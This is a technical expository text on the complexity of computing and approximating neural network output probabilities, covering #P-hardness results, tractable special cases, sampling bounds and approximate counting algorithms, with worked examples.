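This proof needs enormous weights. A formula with 300 variables and 1,000 clauses leads to weights with up to 1,300 digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, a method called dynamic programming counts the inputs quickly. It takes the inputs one at a time and records how many selections lead to each sum. Here is the full calculation for weights 2, 3 and 4 and threshold 6:

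| Weights used so far | Sum 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Each row is the row above it plus a copy of that row shifted to the right by the new weight. Three of the eight inputs reach the threshold, so the output probability is 3/8. The method also works with negative weights, because replacing a bit x by 1 − x makes its weight positive and otherwise changes only the threshold.

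The table has about n × T entries. For 100 inputs with weights up to 1,000, that is at most about ten million entries, compared with about 10^30 possible combinations of input values. With a 1,300-digit threshold, even one row would be too long to write down. The method is called "pseudo-polynomial" because its running time is polynomial in the size of the weights but exponential in their number of digits.

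Real-valued weights are often more precise than necessary. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) give the example of a neuron with weights 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05 and threshold 0.52. It computes the same function on bits as a neuron with weights 1, 1 and −1 and threshold 1. They suggest multiplying real weights by a constant and dropping the remaining decimals, which makes the dynamic program usable but limits the weights to a fixed precision.

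For a single neuron, the majority question is easier than the count. Suppose the weights are positive and add up to W, and the threshold is T. Flipping all bits of an input turns its sum s into W − s, so the sums are symmetric around W/2. If T is greater than W/2, at most half of the inputs reach it. Otherwise, more than half reach it if and only if some input has a sum from T to W − T. Adding up the weights is enough to check such an input, so the majority question is in NP. It is also NP-complete, since for T = W/2 it amounts to deciding whether the weights can be split into two groups with equal sums.

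### The same neuron on real numbers

If the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the output probability is the volume of the part of a cube that lies on one side of a plane. Computing it exactly is #P-hard, by a theorem of Dyer and Frieze that Gunluk (2026), in *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes*, restates, though fast approximations exist. One can derive the hardness from a formula for the volume V(b) of the region where the weighted sum is at most b. For positive weights a1 to an,

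n! × a1 × a2 × ... × an × V(b) = sum over all sets S of inputs of (−1)^|S| × ReLU(b − a(S))^n,

where |S| is the number of inputs in S and a(S) is their total weight. With weights 2, 3 and 4, a sum of at least 6 is as likely as a sum of at most 3, by symmetry. The formula gives 6 × 24 × V(3) = 3^3 − 1^3 = 26, so the probability is 13/72, or about 0.18.

The formula has a term for every subset, and exact volumes reveal how many of these terms are active:

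1. Let the weights be whole numbers. As b moves from a whole number k to k + 1, the right-hand side is a polynomial in b of degree at most n. Its coefficient of b^n is the number of even-sized sets with weight at most k, minus the number of odd-sized ones.
2. Exact volumes at n + 1 values of b in this range determine the polynomial, and so this difference.
3. To prevent even and odd sets from cancelling, add a number M larger than the total of all weights to every weight. Every set of j inputs is now heavier than every set of j − 1 inputs.
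4. At the threshold jM + k, the active terms belong to all the smaller sets, whose number is known, and to the sets of exactly j inputs with original weight at most k. So we can work out how many of the latter there are.
5. Adding up the results for all j gives the knapsack count.

This takes about n^2 volume computations, so a fast exact method for the volume would give a fast exact method for knapsack counting.

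The exact probability is easy to compute when the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, because their weighted sum is also Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance equal to the sum of the squared weights. For weights 2, 3 and 4, the variance is 29, and the probability that the sum is at least 6 is 1 − Φ(6/√29), or about 0.13, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. A computer can quickly calculate this to any number of digits, however many digits the weights have. The probability depends on the weights only through the sum of their squares, so the weights cannot be chosen to encode a formula in it.

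### Many neurons in one layer

A threshold neuron divides the input space into two half-spaces. If a hidden layer of these neurons feeds into an AND, the network outputs 1 on an intersection of half-spaces, which is a polytope if it is bounded. Dyer and Frieze (1988), in *On the Complexity of Computing the Volume of a Polyhedron*, proved that computing the volume of a polytope from a list of its faces or its corners is as hard as computing the permanent of a matrix. The permanent is the determinant without the minus signs, and Valiant had shown that computing it is #P-complete for matrices of zeros and ones. As Gunluk states the theorem, computing the volume is #P-hard even for some families of half-spaces whose weights are all 0, 1 or −1, so the probability can be hard to compute for a layer with many neurons even when no weight is long.

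Suppose each of three neurons compares two inputs, and together they check whether x1 < x3, x2 < x3 and x2 < x4. Of the 24 possible rankings of four numbers, five satisfy all three comparisons, so independent uniform inputs satisfy them with probability 5/24. Brightwell and Winkler proved that counting the rankings that agree with a list of comparisons is #P-complete in general, which Lovasz and Simonovits (1993) describe as a strong improvement on the earlier volume results. Only the order of the inputs matters, so the probability is also 5/24 for independent standard Gaussian inputs. With Gaussian inputs, the exact probability is therefore still hard to compute for a layer of many neurons, although it is easy for one.

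The same example separates the output probability from the average output. The ReLU network

ReLU(x1 − x3) + ReLU(x2 − x3) + ReLU(x2 − x4)

outputs 0 exactly when no comparison fails, so the probability of output 0 is 5/24, and for longer lists of comparisons this probability is #P-hard. But the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, however the terms depend on each other. With Gaussian inputs each term averages 1/√π, so the average output is 3/√π, or about 1.69. Every ReLU network with a single hidden layer has such a closed form for its average over Gaussian inputs. This ends at three hidden layers at the latest, because the clause network with ramps in front has three and its average is #P-hard.

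### One input and three neurons per layer

All these networks have many inputs. Bournez, Cohen, Cohen and Wurm, in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, instead store an entire truth assignment in one real number. They write the number in base 4, using the digit 1 for "true" and 3 for "false". For example, "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. Each of the 2^n assignments to n variables becomes a different point between 0 and 1.

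Skipping the digit 2 lets a continuous function compute the leading digit of a coded number. The number lies between 1/4 and 1/2 if that digit is 1, and is at least 3/4 if it is 3. A function that equals 1 up to 1/2, rises in a straight line to 3 at 3/4, and stays there therefore gives the correct digit for every coded number. Ordinary binary leaves no gap between numbers with different leading digits in which the function could rise.

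The network works like a program with two variables, which the paper calls registers. Register x holds the assignment. Register p starts at 0 and records which clauses have failed. For each clause the network does the following:

1. It replaces p by 3/4 + p/4. In base 4, this puts a 3 in front of the existing digits, which marks the new clause as failed.
2. It reads the leading digit of x. If that variable's value satisfies the clause and the leading digit of p is still 3, the network subtracts 3/4 from p, which turns the 3 into a 0.
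3. It moves the leading digit of x to the end, by multiplying x by 4, subtracting the digit and adding the digit divided by 4^n.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has read all n digits. At that point x has its original value again and is ready for the next clause.

The paper follows this procedure for x = 7/16 and the clauses (y1 OR NOT y2) and (NOT y1 OR y2):

| Step | Digit read | x | p |
|---|---|---|---|
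| start | | 7/16 | 0 |
| open clause 1 | | 7/16 | 3/4 |
| y1 is true, which satisfies clause 1 | 1 | 13/16 | 0 |
| y2 is false, which also satisfies it | 3 | 7/16 | 0 |
| open clause 2 | | 7/16 | 3/4 |
| y1 is true, which doesn't satisfy clause 2 | 1 | 13/16 | 3/4 |
| y2 is false, which doesn't either | 3 | 7/16 | 3/4 |

The final p is 3/4, or 0.30 in base 4, and its digits show that only clause 2 fails. Of the other coded points, 13/16 gives 3/16, because only clause 1 fails, while 5/16 and 15/16 give 0. Two of the four coded points therefore have output 0, matching the formula's two satisfying assignments.

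Three neurons per layer are enough, because an operation on one register takes two neurons and the third holds the other register. The depth grows with the number of variables times the number of clauses. The coded points with output 0 correspond one to one with the satisfying assignments, so counting these points is #P-complete at width 3.

Bournez and colleagues also state that the majority version, which asks whether more than half of the coded points give output 0, is PP-complete at width 3. Their proof starts from formulas with three literals per clause and assumes the majority question is PP-complete for them, which conflicts with Akmal and Williams's polynomial-time algorithm for that question. The proof can be repaired by starting from formulas with long clauses, for which the majority question is PP-complete. The network can handle these because it already reads every digit for every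 clause.

#### From coded points to the whole interval

The coded points have no volume, so these theorems do not cover an input drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1. Bournez and colleagues use a fourth neuron per layer to show that deciding whether any input gives output 0 is also hard over the whole interval. They add a function that is 0 only on or near coded points and some of their shorter prefixes, and a filter that repairs incomplete codes. The filter can turn different inputs into the same code, so the zeros no longer correspond one to one to satisfying assignments. They list as an open problem whether the #P- and PP-completeness results extend to the whole interval.

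The output probability is a volume rather than a number of zeros, and the digit-by-digit rounding from the previous section shows that computing this volume exactly is hard at width 3. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, the network can translate its first n binary digits into a coded point y. For each digit, it first computes r = ReLU((x − 1/2)/d) and then r' = ReLU(1 − r). Outside a ramp of width d, r' is 0 if the binary digit is 1, and 1 if it is 0. The network then appends 1 + 2r' to y as the next base-4 digit, and replaces x by 2x − 1 + r' to expose the next binary digit. Each layer needs only three neurons, for x, y and either r or r'. After n rounds, the network drops x and runs the clause program on y. As before, if d is small enough, the probability of output 0 determines the exact number of satisfying assignments.

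The problem is easy for a network with width 1 and one input. Each layer applies a monotonic function, so the whole network is monotonic. The inputs with output 0 therefore form a single interval, and the paper shows how to find its ends in polynomial time. If the inputs are uniform, the probability is the length of that interval. If they are coded points, it is also easy to count how many lie inside, because in order of size they correspond to the binary numbers from 0 to 2^n − 1. With many input bits, however, the first neuron of even a width-1 network can encode the knapsack problem.

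Width 2 is open. Bournez and colleagues conjecture that even deciding whether some input gives output 0 is NP-hard there.

### Restrictions that make the problem easy

#### Few inputs and few layers

In d dimensions, m hyperplanes create at most about m^d regions, a bound that *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) uses for a related problem. Each ReLU neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off along one hyperplane, so the layer is linear within each region. The next layer cuts every region again in the same way. With two inputs and two hidden layers of 50 neurons each, there are at most 1,276 regions after the first layer and about 1.6 million after the second. An algorithm can go through these regions and add up the volumes of the parts where the output qualifies. Each part is a polytope, and its volume can be computed in polynomial time when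 the number of dimensions is fixed, according to the entry *Volume* in an online catalogue of polytope problems.

The limit on depth is essential even with few inputs, since the width-3 network above has only one. The number of inputs also has to be very small. For ACAS Xu, which has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 10^38 regions, although the real number may be far lower. A cleverer algorithm is unlikely to help much in the worst case. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) concludes that the running time of simple enumeration scales with input dimension essentially as well as any algorithm's can. That result is about deciding whether a network's output is ever positive, but an exact probability would also answer that question, because a ReLU network is continuous and so any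 output that is positive at one point is positive on a region with some volume.

#### Boolean networks with a small state

The knapsack table generalises to any network that reads its input bits in order and only needs to store a little information about them. Shi and colleagues draw such a table as an ordered binary decision diagram, a flow chart that tests the variables in a fixed order. For a neuron with n inputs, the diagram's size is at most proportional to n times the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. To get the output probability, we start with probability 1 at the top, split it equally between the two arrows at each test, and add up what reaches that output.

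One table can cover several neurons if it records their partial sums together. In a binarised network, all weights are 1 or −1 and every neuron outputs one of two values. For a first hidden layer of three neurons on 100 input bits, the table then needs about a million combinations of partial sums. Later layers add little work, however many there are, because they depend on the input only through three bits. With ten neurons in the first layer, the table needs about 10^20 combinations.

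*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) shows that exact SHAP values take polynomial time to compute for binarised networks of bounded width but remain hard to compute for networks of bounded depth. SHAP values divide a network's output among its input variables and are built from average outputs with some variables fixed and the rest random. For any given input, they add up to the network's output minus its average output, so a method for computing them exactly also gives the average.

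They also find that the running time is much shorter if the neurons have low thresholds. A binarised neuron fires when at least R of its inputs have the right value, so the count can stop at R, just as the knapsack table stops at "6 or more". With R = 3, ten neurons need about a million combinations instead of 10^20.

Bounded width makes the exact probability easy to compute for binarised networks, because each neuron passes on only one bit. This doesn't hold for ReLU networks, where a neuron can pass on a number with hundreds of digits. One register of the width-3 network therefore holds the complete input.

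#### Circuits that are nearly trees

For some logical circuits, probabilities can simply be multiplied and added. Shi and colleagues rewrite their example neuron, with inputs A, B and C, as

(NOT C AND (A OR B)) OR (C AND A AND B).

The parts of each AND share no variable, so their probabilities multiply. The two brackets can't both be true, so their probabilities add. The result is 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/2. The inner A OR B must be rewritten as A OR (NOT A AND B) to follow the same rule. If a circuit satisfies both rules at every gate, one pass through it gives the exact probability. *Compilation and Fast Model Counting beyond CNF* (2025) uses these circuits for fast counting.

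The hard part is finding such a circuit, which Shi and colleagues note is NP-hard even for one neuron with arbitrary weights. Their method for whole-number weights worked on networks with hundreds of inputs, compared with dozens for an earlier method. But the combined circuit of a network can still grow exponentially.

The exact probability is guaranteed to be easy to compute for circuits of bounded treewidth, a number that measures how far a graph is from being a tree. If the wiring has treewidth k and every gate has two inputs, we can arrange the gates in a tree of overlapping groups of at most k + 1. An algorithm then works from the leaves to the root and stores one count for each setting of a group's gates, or at most 2^(k+1) counts per group. Ordinary layers don't have low treewidth unless they are narrow, because connecting each of n inputs to each of m neurons already produces a treewidth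 equal to the smaller of n and m.

#### Linear maps of Gaussians

A network without ReLUs turns Gaussian inputs into a Gaussian output, so the formula for one neuron applies at any depth. The probability is also manageable when the first hidden layer has only a few neurons. If that layer has k neurons, the rest of the network depends on the inputs only through k Gaussian sums, so the n-dimensional problem becomes k-dimensional. For two sums with mean 0 and correlation ρ, the probability that both are positive is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). The sums x1 − x2 and x2 − x3 have correlation −1/2, which gives 1/6. This matches a direct count, since both sums are positive only when x1 > x2 > x3, one of six equally likely orderings. This shortcut fails for uniform inputs, because the distribution of even a single sum is #P-hard to compute exactly.

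| Network | Input distribution | Exact output probability |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold neuron, long weights | Uniform bits | #P-hard |
| One threshold neuron, small whole-number weights | Uniform bits | Polynomial time |
| One threshold neuron, long weights | Uniform between 0 and 1 | #P-hard |
| One threshold neuron, or a threshold on any linear map | Gaussian | Closed form |
| One hidden layer with many neurons, weights 0, 1 and −1 | Uniform between 0 and 1, or Gaussian | #P-hard |
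| One input, width 1 | Coded points, or uniform between 0 and 1 | Polynomial time |
| One input, width 2, any depth | Coded points, or uniform between 0 and 1 | Open |
| One input, width 3, any depth | Coded points, or uniform between 0 and 1 | #P-hard |
| Fixed number of inputs and layers | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Polynomial time |
| Binarised network of bounded width | Uniform bits | Polynomial time |
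| Boolean circuit of bounded treewidth | Uniform bits | Polynomial time |

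## Does an approximate answer make the problem easy?

Whether an approximate answer makes the problem easy depends on how we measure the error. For every network, random sampling can estimate the probability to within a small additive error with little computation. Guaranteeing a small relative error is NP-hard in general, but it can be done efficiently for several kinds of network, even though computing their exact probability is #P-hard.

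### How many samples a small additive error takes

Suppose we run a network on N independent random inputs and report the fraction that meet the condition. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent numbers between 0 and 1, limits the chance that this fraction misses the true probability p by ε or more:

Pr(|fraction − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · e^(−2Nε²).

To keep the chance of failure at or below δ, we set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for N:

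N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. This gives ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,444.4, so 18,445 runs are enough.

The formula doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the size of the network. The same 18,445 runs are enough for a network with eight possible inputs and for one with 2^784, although each run of a larger network takes longer. Reducing the chance of failure to one in a billion raises N only to 107,083, but making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs. The bound also overestimates the number of runs needed. If p is close to 1/2, the usual bell-curve approximation gives about 9,600 runs for the same accuracy and confidence.

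Approximating the probability by sampling doesn't contradict the #P-hardness of computing it exactly. Sampling works just as well on the clause network of a formula with 300 variables. But if the formula has only a few satisfying assignments, the estimate will be zero, which is correct to within 0.01 but can't be used to find the number of satisfying assignments.

### A gap around the threshold

Additive estimates can also tell us whether the true probability p is at least a threshold t, provided we know that p is either at least t or below t − γ. Wäldchen and colleagues draw 2 ln(3)/γ² samples and answer "yes" if the fraction is at least t − γ/2, halfway between the two cases. The answer is wrong only if the fraction misses p by at least γ/2 in one particular direction. The one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of this by e^(−Nγ²/2), which is 1/3 for this N.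 The algorithm is therefore correct with probability at least 2/3, as BPP requires.

With a gap γ of 0.1, this takes 220 samples. For a network with 100 input bits and a majority of a single input, the gap is 2^(−100), which takes about 3.5 × 10^60 samples. The running time is polynomial if 1/γ is at most polynomial in the network's size.

Some problems that involve the probability remain hard even when the probability itself is easy to estimate. Wäldchen and colleagues study the problem of finding the size of the smallest set of input bits that nearly fixes the output. They prove that, even with a promised gap, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this size within a factor of d^(1−α) unless P equals NP, where d is the number of input bits and α is any number between 0 and 1. A trivial algorithm that always answers d achieves a factor of d.

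The proof turns the choice of a set of inputs to fix into the choice of a truth assignment. It replaces each variable of a formula with an AND of several copies, and the given input sets every copy to 1. Fixing all the copies of a variable makes their AND equal to 1, while leaving them random makes it almost always 0. A small set that makes the formula true with high probability therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Sampling can quickly check any proposed set, but finding such a set remains hard.

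### Very small errors and very large outputs

For a network with n input bits, an estimate with additive error below half of 2^(−n) can be rounded to the exact probability. But the problem is already #P-hard at much larger errors. A formula with slightly fewer than √n variables can be encoded in a network with n inputs, most of which don't affect the output. The output probability is then a multiple of roughly 2^(−√n), so an additive error well below 2^(−√n) is small enough to recover the number of satisfying assignments. The same argument works with n^c in place of √n for any constant c above 0. Guaranteeing an error of 2^(−n^0.01) is therefore #P-hard, although sampling achieves errors such as 1/n or 1/n^3 in polynomial time.

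Hoeffding's inequality also requires the sampled numbers to be bounded. They always are when we estimate an output probability, because each run contributes 0 or 1, but they may not be when we estimate an average output. If the outputs spread over a range of length R, the number of samples needed grows by a factor of R^2. Suppose we multiply the output of the clause network by 2^n. Its average output is then the number of satisfying assignments, so an estimate with an additive error of 0.4 gives the exact count. Guaranteeing even a constant additive error is therefore #P-hard. The factor 2^n takes only n + 1 binary digits to write, and n extra layers that each double the output have the same effect.

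A similar trick explains a hardness result that seems to conflict with sampling. In *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) consider networks whose neurons fail at random and then output 0. They claim that the expected change in the output is NP-hard to compute even with a constant additive error. Their proof feeds a list of M whole numbers into a network that tests whether the surviving numbers add up to zero. If each number fails with probability p, a particular set of survivors may have probability as low as p^M, so they multiply the output by 2ε/p^M so that even one such set can be detected despite an additive error of ε. The hardness comes from these huge outputs. In the printed proof, they also overlook that the sum is zero when all the numbers fail, which means the expected output is never zero. Testing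 for a positive target sum instead fixes this.

Sampling still works when outputs are unbounded, as long as large values are rare enough. The number of runs needed is proportional to the output's variance divided by ε^2, and that variance is often moderate for Gaussian inputs.

### Why a small relative error is NP-hard

On a clause network, an estimate within any finite factor of the true probability decides SAT, because the estimate is zero exactly when the probability is zero. General networks therefore have no FPRAS unless NP equals RP. An FPRAS is a randomised algorithm that, with high probability, achieves any chosen relative error r in time polynomial in the input size and 1/r. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time without ever giving a false "yes", though it may sometimes give a false "no".

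An FPRAS would put SAT, and therefore every other problem in NP, in RP. Running it with r = 1/2 tells us, with high probability, whether a formula has a satisfying assignment. If it does, we set the first variable to 1 and run the FPRAS again. If the answer is now "no", we set the variable to 0 instead. After doing this for every variable, we have a complete assignment and can check it directly. We answer "yes" only if this check succeeds, so a "yes" is always right, as RP requires.

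Real-valued inputs don't make approximation easier. For the network by Feischl and colleagues, estimating the average output to within any finite factor is enough to decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

#### Formulas without negation

Approximating the probability is hard even when it is known to be above zero. In 1996 Dan Roth proved that it is NP-hard to approximate the number of satisfying assignments even for the trivially satisfiable formulas from Valiant's theorem, in which every clause is an OR of two variables without negations. For formulas on n variables, this holds for approximation within a factor of 2^(n^(1−c)), for any constant c above 0.

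We can derive this from graphs. Draw a point for each variable and a line for each clause. In a satisfying assignment, no line connects two variables that are both 0, so the variables set to 0 form what graph theory calls an independent set. The size of the largest independent set is NP-hard to compute, and a rough count of satisfying assignments reveals it:

1. Replace each of the n variables by k copies. Replace each clause by k^2 clauses that connect every copy of one variable to every copy of the other.
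2. An independent set of s points in the original graph now corresponds to (2^k − 1)^s satisfying assignments, because at each of its points any nonempty group of copies can be 0.
3. If the largest independent set has s points, the total count is at least (2^k − 1)^s. It is at most 2^n times as large, since the original graph has at most 2^n independent sets.
4. One more point in the largest set multiplies the lower bound by 2^k − 1. If k is much larger than n, this outweighs both the factor 2^n and a large error in the estimate.

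For (x1 OR x2) AND (x2 OR x3), the largest independent set consists of x1 and x3. With k = 10, the new formula has 30 variables, 200 clauses and 1,049,599 satisfying assignments, which is about 2^20.001. Dividing the exponent by 10 gives 2.0001, which rounds to 2, the size of the largest set. An estimate off by a factor of eight in either direction would change the exponent by 3 and the result by 0.3, which would still round to 2.

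The matching networks are simple. Each neuron in the first hidden layer computes ReLU(1 − xi − xj) for two inputs xi and xj, and the second hidden layer is a single neuron that combines their outputs.

### What sampling costs when the output is rare

Sampling achieves a small relative error if the output isn't too rare. The standard deviation of the sampled fraction is the square root of p(1 − p)/N. Dividing it by p gives the typical relative error, and setting that equal to r gives

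N = (1 − p)/(p r²),

which is about 1/(p r²) for small p. For p = 10^-9 and a relative error of 10 per cent, N is 10^11, or 100 billion runs. We need about a hundred hits to get within 10 per cent, and a hit comes once in a billion runs. At a thousand runs per second, this takes about three years. To be within 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes nearly four times as many runs.

Hoeffding's formula would greatly overestimate the number of runs needed here, because it doesn't take into account that the fraction fluctuates less when p is small. For an additive error of 10^-10, it gives about 2 × 10^20 runs.

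We don't need to know p in advance, because we can keep running the network until it has produced a hundred hits and then divide a hundred by the number of runs. This never stops if p is zero. On n bits, a positive p can be as small as 2^(−n), and the number of runs needed is then exponential in n.

### Structures that allow a small relative error

For some networks, we can replace plain sampling with a method that works however rare the output is. The usual approach is to find a larger set that is easy to count and sample from, but not too much larger than the set of qualifying inputs.

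#### OR of ANDs

Consider a network that computes an OR of m terms, where each term is an AND of variables or negated variables. In 1983, Karp and Luby found an FPRAS for the probability that such a formula is true. A term with k literals is true for exactly 2^(n−k) assignments, so we know the size of each term's set. Simply adding up these sizes counts some assignments more than once, and the algorithm measures the overcount by sampling:

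1. Add up the sizes of all m sets and call the total S.
2. Pick a term at random, with probability proportional to the size of its set, and then pick a random assignment that makes it true.
3. Score a hit if no earlier term in the list is also true for this assignment.
4. After many repetitions, multiply the fraction of hits by S.

Each satisfying assignment counts as a hit only for the first term it makes true. The chance of a hit is therefore the true count divided by S, which is at least 1/m because no assignment makes more than m terms true. About m/r² repetitions are enough for relative error r.

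For (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3), the sets have sizes 2 and 4, so S is 6. Five of the six pairs of a term and an assignment count as hits. The exception is the second term with the assignment 1, 1, 0, because that assignment also makes the first term true. Multiplying 5/6 by 6 gives the correct count of 5.

Karp and Luby's method has a much greater advantage over plain sampling when the output is rare. If a formula has 300 variables and 1,000 terms of 40 literals each, it is true with probability at most 1,000/2^40, or about 9 × 10^-10. To reach a relative error of 10 per cent, plain sampling takes more than 100 billion runs, while Karp and Luby's method takes at most 100,000.

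The same network outputs 0 when all its terms are false. A term is false when at least one of its literals is false, so this condition is a CNF formula. The probability of output 1 therefore has an FPRAS, but the probability of output 0 for the same network has none unless NP equals RP. The two probabilities add up to 1, but subtracting an estimate from 1 doesn't preserve its relative error. If the probability of output 1 is 0.999999999, an estimate of 1 has a tiny relative error, but subtracting it from 1 gives an estimate of 0 for the probability of output 0, which is a relative error of 100%.

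For the clause networks used in the hardness proofs, the roles of the two outputs are reversed. We can estimate the probability of output 0 with a small relative error, but doing the same for output 1 is hard. The two outputs do not differ in this way under exact computation or additive error.

#### One threshold neuron

Counting the inputs on which a single threshold neuron outputs 0 is the knapsack problem from the previous section, and it is #P-complete if the weights are long numbers. Dyer showed in 2003 how to approximate the count by combining rounding with sampling. Suppose the weights a1 to an are positive and at most b, and we want to count the selections with total weight at most b. (We can leave out any item heavier than b, since it never fits.)

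We replace each weight a by n² · a/b, rounded down to a whole number, and the capacity b by n². The new numbers are small enough for the dynamic program from the previous section to count the selections that fit, and we can also use its table to draw such selections at random. Rounding down only makes items lighter, so every selection that fitted before still fits.

Some selections fit only because of the rounding. Rounding lowers a selection's total weight by at most b/n, so these selections weigh more than b but at most b + b/n. Each has at most n items, so its heaviest item weighs more than b/n, and removing that item leaves a selection that truly fits. At most n of these selections can lead to the same one in this way, so the rounded problem has at most n + 1 times as many solutions as the original.

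We can therefore draw random solutions of the rounded problem and check what fraction of them are also solutions with the original weights. The fraction is at least 1/(n + 1), so about (n + 1)/r² draws give relative error r. With 100 inputs, even if the weights have 1,300 digits, the table has about a million entries and about 10,000 draws give a relative error of 10 per cent.

This works for both outputs, unlike with an OR of ANDs. Flipping all the input bits turns "the sum is at least T" into "the sum is at most W − T", where W is the total weight, and that is again a knapsack problem. In 2011, Gopalan, Klivans, Meka, Štefankovič, Vempala and Vigoda published an approximation algorithm for the problem that makes no random choices.

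#### Convex regions

If the inputs are uniform real numbers and the network computes an AND of threshold neurons, the inputs that make it output 1 form a convex region. The exact volume of this region is #P-hard to compute, but Dyer, Frieze and Kannan found an FPRAS for it in 1989.

The method estimates a tiny volume by multiplying a known volume by a series of moderate ratios. We start with a small ball of known volume inside the region and grow it in steps, so that the part of the region inside the ball at most doubles each time. At each step, we draw random points from the larger part and count how many also lie in the smaller part, which is at least about half of them. Dividing the number of points drawn by this count estimates the growth factor for that step. Multiplying the volume of the first ball by all the growth factors estimates the volume of the region. The number of steps is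 polynomial even if the region fills only a fraction 2^(−n) of the cube.

The difficult part is drawing random points from a convex region in many dimensions. Dyer, Frieze and Kannan do this with a random walk that takes small steps and stays inside the region. They proved that the walk spreads over the region in polynomial time, because a convex region has no narrow passage between two large parts. In a region with such a passage, the walk could be trapped in one part for an exponentially long time.

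The difficulty of approximation depends heavily on whether the inputs are bits or real numbers. Every clause of a CNF formula is a threshold neuron, so ANDs of threshold neurons on bits include all clause networks, and approximating the probability to within a small relative error is NP-hard by reduction from SAT. On real inputs, linear programming can decide in polynomial time whether the qualifying region of an AND of threshold neurons is empty, so the argument from SAT doesn't apply. The hardness proofs for real inputs get around this by using ramps to cut the qualifying region into many separate pieces near the corners of the cube.

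### Approximate counting with an NP solver

For general networks, approximating the probability to within a small relative error is NP-hard, but not much harder than NP. Stockmeyer showed in 1983 that approximate counting lies within the polynomial hierarchy. In one form of his result, an algorithm that makes random choices can approximate any #P count in polynomial time if it has an NP oracle, a hypothetical device that solves any NP problem in one step.

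The method repeatedly halves the set of solutions, on average, until none remain. Each halving uses a random parity constraint, which includes each variable with probability 1/2 and requires the sum of the included variables to be even or odd, also chosen at random. Each solution satisfies the constraint with probability 1/2. For example, the formula (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3) has five satisfying assignments, and requiring x1 + x2 to be even keeps three of them. After k such constraints, an average of K/2^k of the original K solutions remain. Deciding whether any remain is an NP problem.

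If 2^k is at least 8K, the chance that any solution survives is at most 1/8. If 2^k is at most K/8, the chance that none survive is also at most 1/8, because any two solutions survive almost independently, so the number of survivors stays close to its average. Repeating the test for each k and taking the majority answer shows the k at which solutions stop surviving, which gives K within a factor of 16.

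We can improve the accuracy by applying the method to 30 independent copies of the formula joined by AND. The combined formula has K^30 solutions, so we take the 30th root of the result to estimate K. This reduces an error factor of 16 to less than 1.1, so the estimate is within 10 per cent of K.

If NP equals RP, a randomised algorithm could replace the oracle, so there would be an FPRAS for general networks. The converse follows from the argument from SAT, so such an FPRAS exists exactly when NP equals RP.

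Hashing-based counting is the practical form of this method, and programs such as ApproxMC use a SAT solver in place of the oracle. They add parity constraints only until a few dozen solutions remain, count those, and multiply the count by 2^k. This avoids the 30 copies, but each call to the solver can still take exponential time in the worst case.

### Can a deterministic algorithm match sampling?

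Sampling is random and has a small chance of failure, so we may want a deterministic algorithm that achieves the same additive error. The standard version of this task is the circuit acceptance probability problem, or CAPP. Williams (2010), in *Improving Exhaustive Search Implies Superpolynomial Lower Bounds*, defines it as approximating, to within 1/6, the fraction of inputs that a logical circuit accepts. The circuit has n input bits and polynomially many gates. By Hoeffding's inequality, 33 random inputs are enough for a 2/3 chance of success. CAPP covers ReLU networks on bits, because a circuit of polynomial size can carry out a network's arithmetic.

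An algorithm that solves CAPP with an error of 1/6 can also be used to get much more accurate estimates. To test whether p is above or below some value t, we can build a larger circuit that runs 11,513 independent copies of the original and accepts if at least a fraction t of them accept. The larger circuit accepts with probability at least 0.9 if p is at least t + 0.01, and with probability at most 0.1 if p is at most t − 0.01. An estimate within 1/6 is enough to distinguish these cases, so we can find p to within about 0.01 by trying different values of t.

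#### What P = BPP would give

As Williams notes, CAPP has a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm if and only if PromiseBPP equals P. PromiseBPP extends BPP to questions where an algorithm only has to be right if the input meets a stated promise, such as that a probability lies outside a gap around a threshold. If PromiseBPP equals P, a deterministic algorithm can therefore estimate the output probability of every network in polynomial time, to within any additive error down to 1/n^c. P = BPP for ordinary yes-or-no problems is not known to be enough.

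Most complexity theorists expect both equalities to hold. One reason is that strong enough circuit lower bounds, which are proofs that certain problems need large circuits, would imply that deterministic algorithms can replace randomised ones. The survey *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) explains this connection.

The link between the two is the pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a long one. A generator is good enough for a class of circuits if replacing random inputs with its outputs changes each circuit's acceptance probability by at most ε. We can then estimate that probability by trying every seed and computing the fraction of outputs the circuit accepts. If the seed for n input bits has length proportional to log n, the number of seeds is polynomial in n.

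#### Why even a small improvement would be a breakthrough

The obvious deterministic algorithm for CAPP tries all 2^n inputs. Williams proved that beating it by slightly more than any polynomial factor, for example with a running time of 2^n/n^(log n), would show that some problems in NEXP have no polynomial-size circuits. NEXP is the exponential version of NP, where solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Researchers have long believed that NEXP contains such problems but are far from proving it.

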